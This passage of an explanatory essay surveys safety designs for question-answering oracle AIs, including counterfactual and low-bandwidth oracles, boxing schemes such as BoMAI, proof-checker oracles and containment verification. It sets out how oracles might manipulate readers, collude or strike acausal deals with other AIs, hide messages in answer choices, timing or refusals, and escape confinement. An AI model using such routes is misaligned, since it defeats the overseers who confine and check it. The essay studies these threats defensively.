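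Hudson proposes an alternative in which people can read every answer. Two or more predictors forecast the result of each action a decision-maker might take, and each is scored on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering her towards a more predictable action would help all the predictors equally, so none would gain by it. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can identify the action she most prefers if every predictor knows the true probabilities. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The method avoids the shortage of training data that comes from scoring only unread answers, but its scoring program must be just as secure.

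### Goals beyond the episode

Zero reward discourages manipulation only if the oracle cares about nothing except its current reward. One critic pointed out that an intelligent oracle would expect a nearly identical version of itself to face a similar question soon after it shuts down. If it wants that version to succeed, it has a reason to influence the people who read its answers. Rubi and Johannes describe a counterfactual oracle that distorts its predictions so that people ask it easier questions later.

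Suppose that distorting an answer would lower the oracle's score by 5 if the answer were erased unread. If people read it, they would ask easier questions, which would raise the score by 1 in every later episode with erasure. With a 1% chance of erasure in each episode and 1,000 questions still to come, the distortion has an expected loss of 0.05 and an expected gain of about 9.9. An oracle that maximizes its total score would therefore manipulate its readers, while one that maximizes only its score in the current episode would not, because the gain comes entirely from later episodes.

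Shutting the oracle down after each answer does not change what it cares about. Some participants in the discussion saw the shutdown as just a way of saying that the oracle should maximise its current reward, and preferred to build this into its goal directly. Others thought it might be hard to ensure that the oracle had such a goal. The dispute then depends on whether training would produce an oracle with longer-term goals.

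A commenter called Ofer showed that some training methods would favor models that influence later episodes, even if the methods appear to consider one episode at a time. Suppose the developers replace all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever it fails an episode, and otherwise leave them alone. After a very long time, the surviving model is likely to be one that succeeds in every future episode, by whatever means. If a model could influence people so that later questions were easy, this procedure would tend to keep it.

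Dai replied that gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in the current episode, so it should move away from any model that makes a larger error now to get a smaller one later. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary methods. But Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested that agents with longer-term goals might be simpler or easier for training to find, especially if the boundary between episodes is unclear because one episode can affect the next. Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning doesn't need to plan over several steps, so there is no reason for training to give it a planning horizon.

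Dai's argument is the stronger one for the design he describes, in which a model gives one answer and the error depends only on that answer. Hubinger's concern applies more strongly to a general-purpose model that learned to pursue long-term goals elsewhere before its developers turned it into an oracle. Such a model could answer accurately whenever it might be in a training episode and still have goals that reach beyond the episode. It cannot tell which episodes are for training, so random erasure makes every distortion risky, but the calculation above shows why the risk may be worth taking. Dai added that inner alignment can fail in so many ways that researchers should probably look for a general solution instead of trying to prevent particular failures.

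### Deals between systems that cannot communicate

An oracle that cares only about its current reward can still cause harm if it reasons about what other systems will do. In the simplest example, an oracle forecasts a price two days ahead, and somebody will launch a harmful AI tomorrow whatever the oracle prints. If the forecast stays hidden, the harmful AI will be in control by the time the program scores the forecast, and could set the price to match. In return, the oracle could use the last digits of its forecast to encode a message that leads any readers to launch the harmful AI sooner.

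The oracle and the harmful AI never communicate. The AI rewards the oracle in the possible world where nobody reads the forecast, and the oracle helps the AI in the one where people do. Only one of these worlds is real. Dai noted that the deal therefore requires the AI to give something up in its own world for the sake of another that might have happened.

Philosophers call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, and it lands tails. The predictor asks you for a small sum and explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you a large one, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying gains you nothing now, but people who would pay do better on average. The harmful AI has to be the kind of agent that would pay. The oracle doesn't need this unusual reasoning, because it only predicts that a forecast containing the message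 will turn out to be accurate.

Earlier oracles could also make such a deal. Suppose another oracle makes a two-day forecast one day earlier. The later oracle's message would bring a harmful AI into the earlier oracle's forecasting period, so the earlier oracle could make the same deal. The same reasoning extends backwards through any series of oracles whose forecasting periods overlap. One commenter concluded that nobody should use oracles that can give long answers. Dai thought this was too categorical, since using them might still be the best option in some circumstances.

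Armstrong considered it a genuinely hard problem and suggested several ways to reduce the risk:

- The program could score an oracle only when the operators also hide the answers of every other oracle active during its forecasting period. This requires a complete list of those oracles.
- If everyone agreed on a date that no forecast may span, no series of deals could pass it.
- Forecasts of a few minutes would give a harmful AI very little time to take control and provide the reward.
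- The oracle could receive its reward continuously, with early reward counting far more than late reward, and lose all of it if a shutdown occurs. A late reward from a harmful AI would then not be worth even a small risk of shutdown.

Two oracles can also deal directly with each other, and this could bring about an AI that wasn't already coming. He first thought that such deals could only hasten one that was. Each oracle puts into its answer the design of a harmful AI that would reward the other oracle. If people read the first oracle's answer but not the second's, they build an AI that rewards the second. Each oracle cares only about episodes where nobody reads its answer, so it gives help in the other episodes and receives help in the ones it cares about.

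Some invented numbers show what kind of problem this is. Each oracle's answer stays hidden 1% of the time, independently of the other's. An honest hidden answer earns 6 if no harmful AI appears, and a manipulative one earns 0. If the other oracle's manipulative answer has created a harmful AI, this AI gives 10 for a manipulative answer and 0 for an honest one. The expected rewards for an oracle whose own answer is hidden are then:

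| This oracle's answer | The other oracle is honest | The other oracle is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 0.06 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 9.9 |

Each oracle does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. Both would prefer to be manipulative together, but they can't arrange this by talking to each other, so the result depends on how they reason.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects and treats everything it cannot affect as fixed. Two such oracles stay honest if each expects the other to be honest. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as though it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Two similar oracles that reason this way can both conclude that they should be manipulative. Oesterheld describes the related idea of superrationality,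 Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate.

Functional decision theory has little support in academic philosophy. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains why and gives the referee's reasons for thinking it wrong. But a mistaken theory can still describe how a system behaves. Whether oracles make these deals depends on how training has taught them to reason. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will usually produce causal reasoning, but a clever oracle that reasons differently would give the same answers on historical data.

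Causal reasoning in one oracle is also not enough. Armstrong considered a causal oracle that can read the code of an oracle using functional decision theory. If the functional oracle commits to a manipulative answer, the causal oracle sees this and, by causal reasoning, does best to be manipulative too, which raises its reward in the table from 0.06 to 9.9.

Armstrong therefore proposed a hybrid. The oracle first works out how everyone else would act if its own answer were a fixed default, such as a blank. Then it chooses the best answer given those actions. The other oracle has nothing to gain from a partner it expects to print a blank, so it answers honestly, and the hybrid oracle answers honestly in turn.

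The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Armstrong pointed out himself. If somebody has built the other oracle to be manipulative in every case, the hybrid has to recognise this as an attempt to force a deal. An oracle that reasons this way would also prefer a successor that does not, so the developers would have to preserve this reasoning. The oracle must also know which oracle it is. Ofer objected that a distant superintelligence could simulate the same box and the same question. Armstrong suggested giving such simulations a probability of zero. Ofer replied that developers can't simply put this instruction in a trained model's question, because the simulation could include the same instruction.

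Dai had listed a similar worry among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave open. An oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will eventually interfere with its training signal, and so give the answer they want. He also described a version without a simulation, in which the oracle predicts that a hostile AI or government will take over its training data, and so gives answers that suit the attacker. For these reasons, Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to conclude that their designs were both safe and useful.

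Another example requires no theory of rational choice. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Each simulation still contains the other oracle. Suppose that each oracle's answer could encode the design of an AI that would manipulate both share prices and crop yields to reproduce that design. Each simulation would then contain that AI, introduced by the other oracle's answer, and each oracle would accurately report the resulting prices or yields. The commenter who proposed this example suggested that an oracle should imagine every similar process printing a blank, but nobody has a precise definition of "similar".

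Each of these deals requires an oracle that has room in its answer for a design or a persuasive message, knows how to write one, and expects the result to take control before the program scores the forecast. The deals are a serious objection to a proof that is supposed to hold for unlimited capability, but a weak one to the network in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment or to any oracle that prints a price to the nearest unit.

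### When knowing less makes a deal more attractive

A commenter suggested that these deals might appear early in the development of oracles, because an oracle that knows less has more to gain from them. For example, an oracle that is unsure about tomorrow's weather could print a message asking people to reward all oracles, on the chance that other oracles in the same position would do the same. Someone replied that the message works only if it produces a harmful AI in time and the other oracle's answer stays hidden, which would not be very likely at first. The commenter answered that a convincing argument might be enough without a harmful AI, if it led people to rerun each oracle's program, find out what it had predicted, and report that prediction back to it as the truth.

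Suppose that a successful deal earns the oracle 10, and that putting the message in its answer lowers its score by 1 if the deal fails. If *h* is the expected score for an honest answer, the deal is worth attempting when its probability of success exceeds 1 / (11 − *h*). An oracle that predicts the weather well enough to score 9.8 needs a probability of more than 83%. An oracle that scores only 4 needs just over 14%.

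Better knowledge of the weather therefore weakens the oracle's motive to make the deal, but to carry it out the oracle must also be able to persuade people and reason about other oracles. If all of its abilities improve together, the deal becomes less attractive but more likely to succeed, so the risk could rise or fall. The most worrying oracle is very persuasive but knows little about the subject of the question. A language model that writes well but forecasts badly would be closer to this than a specialised weather model. A safety argument would then need a lower bound on the oracle's accuracy as well as an upper bound on its persuasiveness.

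The premises accumulate as the assumed capability grows, because a planner among other oracles needs everything that an ordinary learner needs as well:

| Assumed capability | Failure mode | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, working alone | Too few training episodes, or training on outcomes that its answers have influenced | Operators hide enough answers and do not ask again after an erasure |
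| Ordinary learner, among other oracles | Forecasts become self-fulfilling through the other oracles' published answers | All oracles that affect the same outcome hide their answers together |
| Planner that understands its scoring | It manipulates the scoring program, the data feed or the random device | These parts resist the planner, or training has produced a model that does not try |
| Planner with goals beyond the episode | It uses published answers to influence later episodes | Training has produced a system that cares only about its current answer |
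| Planner that reasons about other systems | It makes deals with other oracles or with future AIs | Forecasting periods do not overlap, joint erasure covers every oracle, or the oracle's reasoning rules out deals |
| Skilled persuader that knows little about the question | It gains more from a deal than from an honest answer | The oracle is accurate enough that a deal offers it little |

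## Limiting the answers: how few bits are safe and what they are worth

Most of the deals that could corrupt a counterfactual oracle need an answer long enough to hold a persuasive message or a machine design. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves no room for either because the oracle can choose only from a short list *L* of answers that its operators fixed in advance. People read every answer, so the operators don't lose any to erasure.

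The operators can examine each item on the list, or they can estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow every message shorter than that. The second method is more flexible, but nobody knows how to measure *K*, which depends on the question, how persuasive the oracle is, and who reads the answer. If the operator already has the plans for a dangerous machine and asks whether to build it, the single word "yes" is long enough to be dangerous.

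The list supplies part of the question and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose the list names some companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank that the chosen company reaches. With three companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the winner, 0.5 for the runner-up and 0 for the last. The episode then ends, and the oracle must not care about anything that happens afterwards.

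### Thirty-two answers or a thousand

Five bits allow 2⁵ = 32 answers, which one person could check in a morning. Two five-bit answers allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. One bit a day for a year allows 2³⁶⁵ sequences, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹, although the year's output would fill only 46 characters of ordinary text.

These figures have to include every choice the oracle makes. If it can also choose which second of a minute to reply in, the 32 answers become 1,920 signals, or almost 11 bits.

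Checking each answer separately does not ensure that combinations of answers are safe. Suppose a cleaning firm lets an oracle pick two products from a list of 32. Someone who checked each product on the list separately would approve both bleach and ammonia, because each is safe when used alone as directed, but mixing them releases a toxic gas.

An oracle that picked at random would name this pair once in 512 attempts on average, while one whose goal was to poison the staff would name it every time. The difference is even larger for an oracle that gives one bit a day for a year. It would almost never produce a particular 365-bit sequence by accident, but it could do so on purpose if its goals lasted all year. The year's answers would then form a single message, and no single day's answer would look suspicious.

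Two oracles that each care only about their own reward can create the same problem by colluding. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The safety of this approach depends on whether the operators can check the first half by itself.

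A lock with two dials, each with 32 positions, shows the difference. Suppose a separate oracle works out the right position for each dial. If the first dial clicks at the right position, the operators can test the first oracle's answer, reward the oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If nothing happens until both dials are right, the operators can't reward either oracle until both have answered. Each oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message, expecting a much higher reward once the message has led people to release them.

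Settling the first reward early works only if nothing can raise it later. One commenter on a related proposal wondered whether new oracles might cooperate with ones already scrapped, in a long plan to break out and reward them all. An oracle that cares only about the reward it receives before shutdown would gain nothing from such a plan, so the argument depends on the oracle's goal as well as on a short list of answers.

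### Answers that change the outcome

A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose that if the oracle said nothing, company A's shares would rise by 5% next week, B's by 4% and C's by 1%. Investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names. If their buying adds half a percentage point, naming B takes it only to 4.5%, so only naming A earns the full reward. If it adds two points, B reaches 6% when named and beats A, so naming either one earns the full reward. If it adds five points, C also reaches 6% when named, so any of the three answers earns it.

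Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax 𝔼(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(*R*(*o*′)).

In other words, the answer that would score best if the oracle printed a blank must still score best when people read a real answer. The low-bandwidth oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual one. The half-point case meets this condition, and the five-point case doesn't. To tell them apart, the operators must know how strongly investors will react, and shortening the list doesn't help them find out.

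Some questions have no obvious correct answer even afterwards. For example, a funder might ask which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. Judges make this comparison and may use their own taste. This makes the design much more useful, but it rewards the oracle for choosing projects that impress the judges, and the list is safe only if none of the projects is dangerous to carry out.

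### One bit between two plans

The number of permitted answers matters less if the oracle cannot control what they contain. *How to safely use an optimizer*, an online forum post, proposes letting an untrustworthy oracle write long answers, such as machine designs, while randomly banning most of them. It assumes that many answers would be good enough and that very few of those are dangerous.

Suppose that 10¹² designs would be good enough and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The operators pick a random hash function, which assigns each design one of 10 million numbers, and accept only designs with the number 1. The chance that any dangerous design has that number is at most 1,000 / 10⁷, or one in 10,000. About 100,000 good designs have it, and the chance that none does is below one in 100,000. A simple program can check that the oracle's design is good enough and has the right number. According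 to the post, the strict form of the method would be safe even with an all-powerful oracle, because there would almost certainly be no dangerous design left to find.

In the comments, a critic disputed the assumption that dangerous answers are rare. In the critic's example, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Any such plan needs a database, and two respectable ones would work equally well, but people often leave one of them on insecure default settings, which could let an outsider copy the oracle from the project's backups. The oracle uses its single unnoticed bit of influence to discard every draft with the secure database. The reviewers see that all the remaining plans agree, find nothing wrong with them and approve one.

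Others replied that the random ban would not give the oracle that bit. If only two plans survived the ban, the oracle could choose only between two random plans, and both might use the secure database. But if half of all good plans use the insecure database, the chance that at least one surviving plan uses it is 3/4 with two survivors and 1,023/1,024 with ten. The ban does little in this case because its proof requires dangerous plans to be rare. The post's author accepted that people should use the method only for goals that few good plans would achieve by releasing the oracle.

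The same problem affects an oracle that only says "first" or "second" if it also helped choose the two plans. Suppose it narrowed 1,024 candidates to two before the operators asked for its verdict. It could have made 523,776 different shortlists, so the shortlisting gave it about 19 bits of influence and the verdict added only one more.

An oracle can also influence people by refusing to answer. If it claims to find no design with the right number, the operators may be tempted to relax the ban. With ten possible numbers instead of ten million, about 100 dangerous designs would survive, and the oracle could submit one. A commenter pointed out that every question gives the oracle one bit by letting it choose whether to answer, and wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent that way, which would take about 8,000 questions. The author's main defence was to compare the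 results of several different oracles, but this fails if they all withhold answers by the same rule.

### From the Moon to a proof checker

In an informal dialogue, an invented character named Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions is safe. Each time a second invented character, Bob, describes something a far more intelligent system might do, she adds a restriction, until the AI is about as restricted as it can be.

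| Alice's restriction | Capability that it answers | Bob's next objection |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link | Acting on the world with tools or machines | The AI might alter the radio waves through the currents in its transistors |
| Layers of simulation, and no facts about its hardware | Using its own hardware as a transmitter | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
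| No facts about people | Persuasion based on knowledge of its readers | It may deduce a lot from its own code |
| An answer of only a few bits | Sending persuasive messages or hidden designs | It can signal through the time it takes to reply |
| A fixed time for every reply | Signalling by delay | It may give an answer that favours a hostile AI |
| Proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a program checks and never shows to anyone | Lying, or choosing an answer that helps other AIs | None about safety |

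In the fifth row, limiting the bits is no longer enough. Alice wants to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The answer is one bit, and nobody can check it. She expects the oracle to be unable to coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, but Bob thinks it could, and that its answer might therefore steer people towards building one.

Alice therefore gives up questions whose answers nobody can check. Her final design is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a statement, and the oracle tries to prove it from those axioms. A program checks the proof and prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the program. If the checker works, the oracle can't get a 1 for a statement without a proof, however intelligent it is. It can only decide whether to supply a proof it has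 found.

Bob agrees that this might work, but calls it useless. He wants an achievement large enough to protect people from every other AI that somebody might build, and learning whether a famous conjecture is provable would not do that. He thinks the oracle could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but would have advanced MIRI's research by perhaps a week or a month. Most of the work there is thinking up the right theorems, and researchers rarely know exactly which statement they want to prove.

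Alice suggests that the oracle could also propose theorems, for example about how to build a safe AI. Bob replies that this would again give the oracle a rich channel and a wide choice of what to send through it. It could propose a framework with a hidden flaw and give a valid proof about it. If the oracle's answers are limited enough to prevent this, it can't convey as much as Bob's purpose requires.

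### Getting a whole answer without giving a choice

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replies to Bob's complaint by trying to get more out of a proof checker. It starts with the class NP, which consists of yes-or-no questions where a yes can be checked quickly with the help of a certificate. For example, a host might ask whether 100 guests can sit at ten tables without putting enemies at the same table, and a valid seating plan would be a certificate.

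The checker can safely announce that a valid plan exists, but showing the host the plan is riskier. If there are 1,024 valid plans, the oracle could send a ten-bit message through its choice of plan. Silence is ambiguous, because there may be no valid plan, or the oracle may have failed to find one or refused to cooperate.

Interactive proofs address both difficulties. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, who makes random choices that the prover cannot see. In a familiar example, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone, and asks the prover whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the prover would guess right half the time, and would guess right in 20 straight rounds about once in a million attempts.

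Computer scientists have proved that this method can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The oracle can therefore now prove a "no" answer as well as a "yes".

The host can then get the seating plan one bit at a time. Suppose a plan takes 400 bits. She asks whether any valid plan starts with 0. If the oracle proves that one does, she writes 0, and if it proves that none does, she writes 1. She then asks about the second bit, and after 400 questions she has the valid plan that comes first in numerical order. All 400 bits have left the box, but the oracle chose none of them, because only one valid plan can come first. A safety argument therefore has to limit the number of bits the oracle can choose, which can be very small even when the answer is long.

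The oracle can still refuse to continue. If the host gives up at the first refusal, there are only 401 possible outcomes, or less than nine bits of choice. If she tries a different question after every refusal, the oracle can use its refusals to guide her towards questions that suit it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this problem potentially fatal. It suggests replacing oracles that seem uncooperative, or committing in advance to which question will follow each possible response. The timing of replies is easier to deal with, because operators could always wait for a fixed period.

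The method could find software designs that meet a specification, or flaws in existing software. It is less clear whether it could achieve anything on the scale that Bob wants, because someone would first have to describe the goal, such as a safe molecular machine, in mathematical terms. A unique answer can also be harmful. If an engineer asks for the algorithm with the lowest error on some data, the oracle cannot choose a malicious one, but the best algorithm by that measure might still behave badly elsewhere. It is also unknown how much extra work the proofs would require from the oracle.

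### Machine-made mathematics in 2026

Alice's other reply was that her oracle could speed up progress in mathematics, and there is now some evidence about that. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger thezvi counted 90 of the problems among the top 500 on one list of open problems.

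The quality is uneven. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. If he is right, Alice was correct that a machine able to prove theorems could advance mathematics a great deal. Bob had mostly conceded this, but objected that such advances would not protect anyone from other AIs, and hundreds of new theorems do not refute that objection.

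The release is also poor evidence for the usefulness of Alice's oracle, which would have printed at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, on the same 4,000 problems, and no proofs. Sometimes, though, a single bit is valuable. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers who learned only that the hypothesis is false would have reason to look for faster algorithms, but they would have to find them themselves.

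Mathematicians read the full texts of the 2026 results, so the restriction that made Alice's oracle safe is absent. OpenAI also claims a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that five physicists are deciding what to do with it. At 2,000 characters a page, that is about 18 million bits. Nobody has reported a hidden message in any of these texts. But the length of the model's answers provides no protection, so a claim that the texts are safe to read has to rest on the model's goals or its lack of some ability.

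Machine checking does not restore the restriction. About 42% of the main results in the October release have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), but Lean checks the code and not the prose that most people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) tested how far the two can differ by giving ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so, and Lean accepted the result.

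Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output to control a certain function, but the matching Lean code needs five and reaches its result by another route. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is right, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI told reporters that its models may have found two separate proofs. A system with two proofs can choose which to show, and the seating-plan method removes that choice by accepting only one answer.

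The model may also have chosen some of its own questions. Several mathematicians found certain problems so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the model did choose them, the release also failed Alice's requirement that people choose the theorems in advance, and the model was doing part of the work that Bob considered most valuable but too dangerous to allow.

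A one-bit answer keeps most of its value when people already have the thing they are asking about. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* suggests that mathematical oracles could help prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. For example, the engineers have the code of the small filter that passes on only 32 approved answers, and they can write down what it must never do. If the provability oracle returned a 1, they would know that the filter never does those things, without anyone reading the proof. They would learn nothing from a 0, since the filter might be faulty or the oracle might have chosen not to help.

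## What the box and its human keepers are assumed to withstand

Even a proof that the filter's code is correct would not tell the engineers whether the oracle has another way to reach the outside, such as a forgotten network cable, or whether a tired operator might one day remove the filter. A claim that a box holds rests on three premises, and a different ability threatens each of them:

- The listed channels are the only ones. A system that understands its hardware and surroundings well enough might find a path that the designers missed.
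- The software barrier works as specified. A system that is good at finding software flaws might break it.
- The people in charge do not let the system out. A persuasive system might change their minds.

As with the talker and the hacker, evidence for one premise says little about the other two.

### Walls and locks

*Thinking Inside the Box* recommends physical barriers for every oracle but concludes that they are not enough to make one safe. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes possible barriers. The builders put the computer in a Faraday cage that contains inert gas or a vacuum, and bury the cage in a concrete bunker. They give the oracle no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it cannot start manufacturing things. They can also surround the cage with explosives for a gatekeeper to set off.

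According to the paper, "dumb" precautions are likely to work better than clever ones. An oracle might hack an advanced lock by making a light blink, because opening the lock takes only information, which an intelligent system can produce. It couldn't kick down a wall without limbs, so a wall is a good barrier against any level of intelligence, provided that the system can't get limbs or use someone else's.

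Barriers to information are harder to judge. Builders could reset the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans, or run it on a virtual machine inside another to confuse it about where it is. They could also restrict what it learns, but the paper describes this as less useful because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the questions themselves. If an engineer asks which of two alloys lasts longer in seawater at 4°C, the oracle could infer that people are probably building something for cold seas, can make both alloys, and don't know the answer. Nobody can calculate how much a superintelligence would learn from this, so withholding data is a weak basis for assuming that an oracle does not know its situation.

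According to the paper, an oracle behind well-designed physical barriers can escape only by manipulating people. The explosives do little to prevent this, because they depend on a gatekeeper who is still willing to use them.

### A room whose door ends the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that should remain safe even if the agent can persuade its operator of anything. The operator is locked in a room with the agent, which prints text on a screen. The operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button for the only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

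Suppose 10 steps remain in the episode and the agent expects a reward of 7 from continuing its task. It could instead persuade the operator to walk out and connect it to the internet. By the time he is outside, the agent has received 0 reward for those 10 steps, and nothing he does there can raise it. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward therefore continues its task.

This design relies on an assumption about the agent's goal instead of the operator's strength of will. It also needs a stronger assumption about channels, because the room must now stop messages from a person who may be trying to send them on the agent's behalf.

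Cohen and colleagues sketch a room for this purpose that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and he types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's.

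Cohen and colleagues' argument that almost no information escapes assumes that information can travel only through matter waves, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes, or control any particles he emits through the glass. The hardest channel to block is the solid support under the glass box, because vibrations can travel through it. They would damp the vibrations and then add enough noise to hide what remains. They also consider that a detector outside could, in theory, locate the operator from the neutrinos he blocks, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

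A commenter in an online discussion of the design worried that equipment outside the room would give information another way to escape. Someone replied that the power supply could also go in the inner wall, and that ice on the floor could cool the room. Both fixes are sensible, but somebody has to think of a channel before it can be closed.

### What the agent has to believe

The argument about the door shows that influencing the outside world would not in fact help BoMAI. But the agent acts on learned beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues identify one that would ruin the design. The computer stores each reward in its memory. In one model of the world, the agent's reward is the number the operator entered. In another, it is the number in the memory cell, even if someone changes it later. Both models fit all the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second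 would have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside that eventually altered the stored number.

BoMAI plans with the single model it considers most probable, so Cohen and colleagues give it a bias against models in which events outside the room affect the reward. A model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only *ℓ* memory cells during one, and its initial weight is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. A model in which only the room affects the reward can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, while one in which outside events also affect it has to keep track of them during the episode, which should take more cells.

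For example, suppose the first model needs 100 cells and the second needs 110, and the two are otherwise equally probable. With *β* = 1/2, the first starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as the second. With *β* = 1/10, it starts out 10 billion times as probable. Observations that both models predict equally well never change this ratio.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. They prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has four steps:

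1. With enough experience, the agent's chosen model predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
2. If *β* is small enough, the chosen model very probably ends up using no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world.
3. By assumption, any model that is accurate but not benign uses more memory than that.
4. The chosen model is therefore eventually benign.

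Step 1 requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues let it consider a set as large as all computable worlds, so no real computer could run the agent. They hope a practical system could later copy the features that make BoMAI safe.

Most of the safety argument depends on step 3, and there is little evidence for it. For each of 10 simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues looked at the smallest neural network that had done better than average. These networks tended to be larger for tasks with more variables. For example, the widest layer had 8 neurons for a pendulum with 3 variables and 400 for a walking robot with 24. But a harder course for the same robot, also with 24 variables, took 1,600 neurons, so the number of variables is not the only thing that affects network size. Cohen and colleagues present this only as preliminary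 evidence. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data on that.

The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. At first, a human mentor chooses the actions in many episodes, and the agent learns from them until it earns at least as much reward as the mentor. A smaller *β* strengthens the guarantee but may prolong this period, because it also lowers the true model's initial weight, which loosens the proven limit on the mentor's involvement. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

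As with the oracle that named the poisonous compound, it is the less capable agent that needs a separate argument.

Even a fully unambitious agent can cause harm. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it might give him a faulty bridge design that looks sound. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of failure safe enough to correct by trial and error. For example, after discovering one faulty proposal, operators could start a new episode and ask the agent for the best argument against the next one. Trial and error works for mistakes that people survive and notice. Cohen and colleagues also discuss blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside the box unless it gets a high reward. The operator could defeat most such threats by doing nothing after he leaves, since the agent can affect the world only through him.

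### Proving the container safe for every output

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) examine the premise that the software barrier works. They study agentic frameworks, the programs that turn an AI's output into actions such as reading a file or using a software tool. They prove that the framework enforces its rules no matter what the AI tells it to do, without proving anything about the AI itself.

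The proof replaces the AI with a procedure that has no code. The proof checker can use only the fact that this procedure returns some action from a fixed set of types, so the proof has to hold for every possible sequence of actions.

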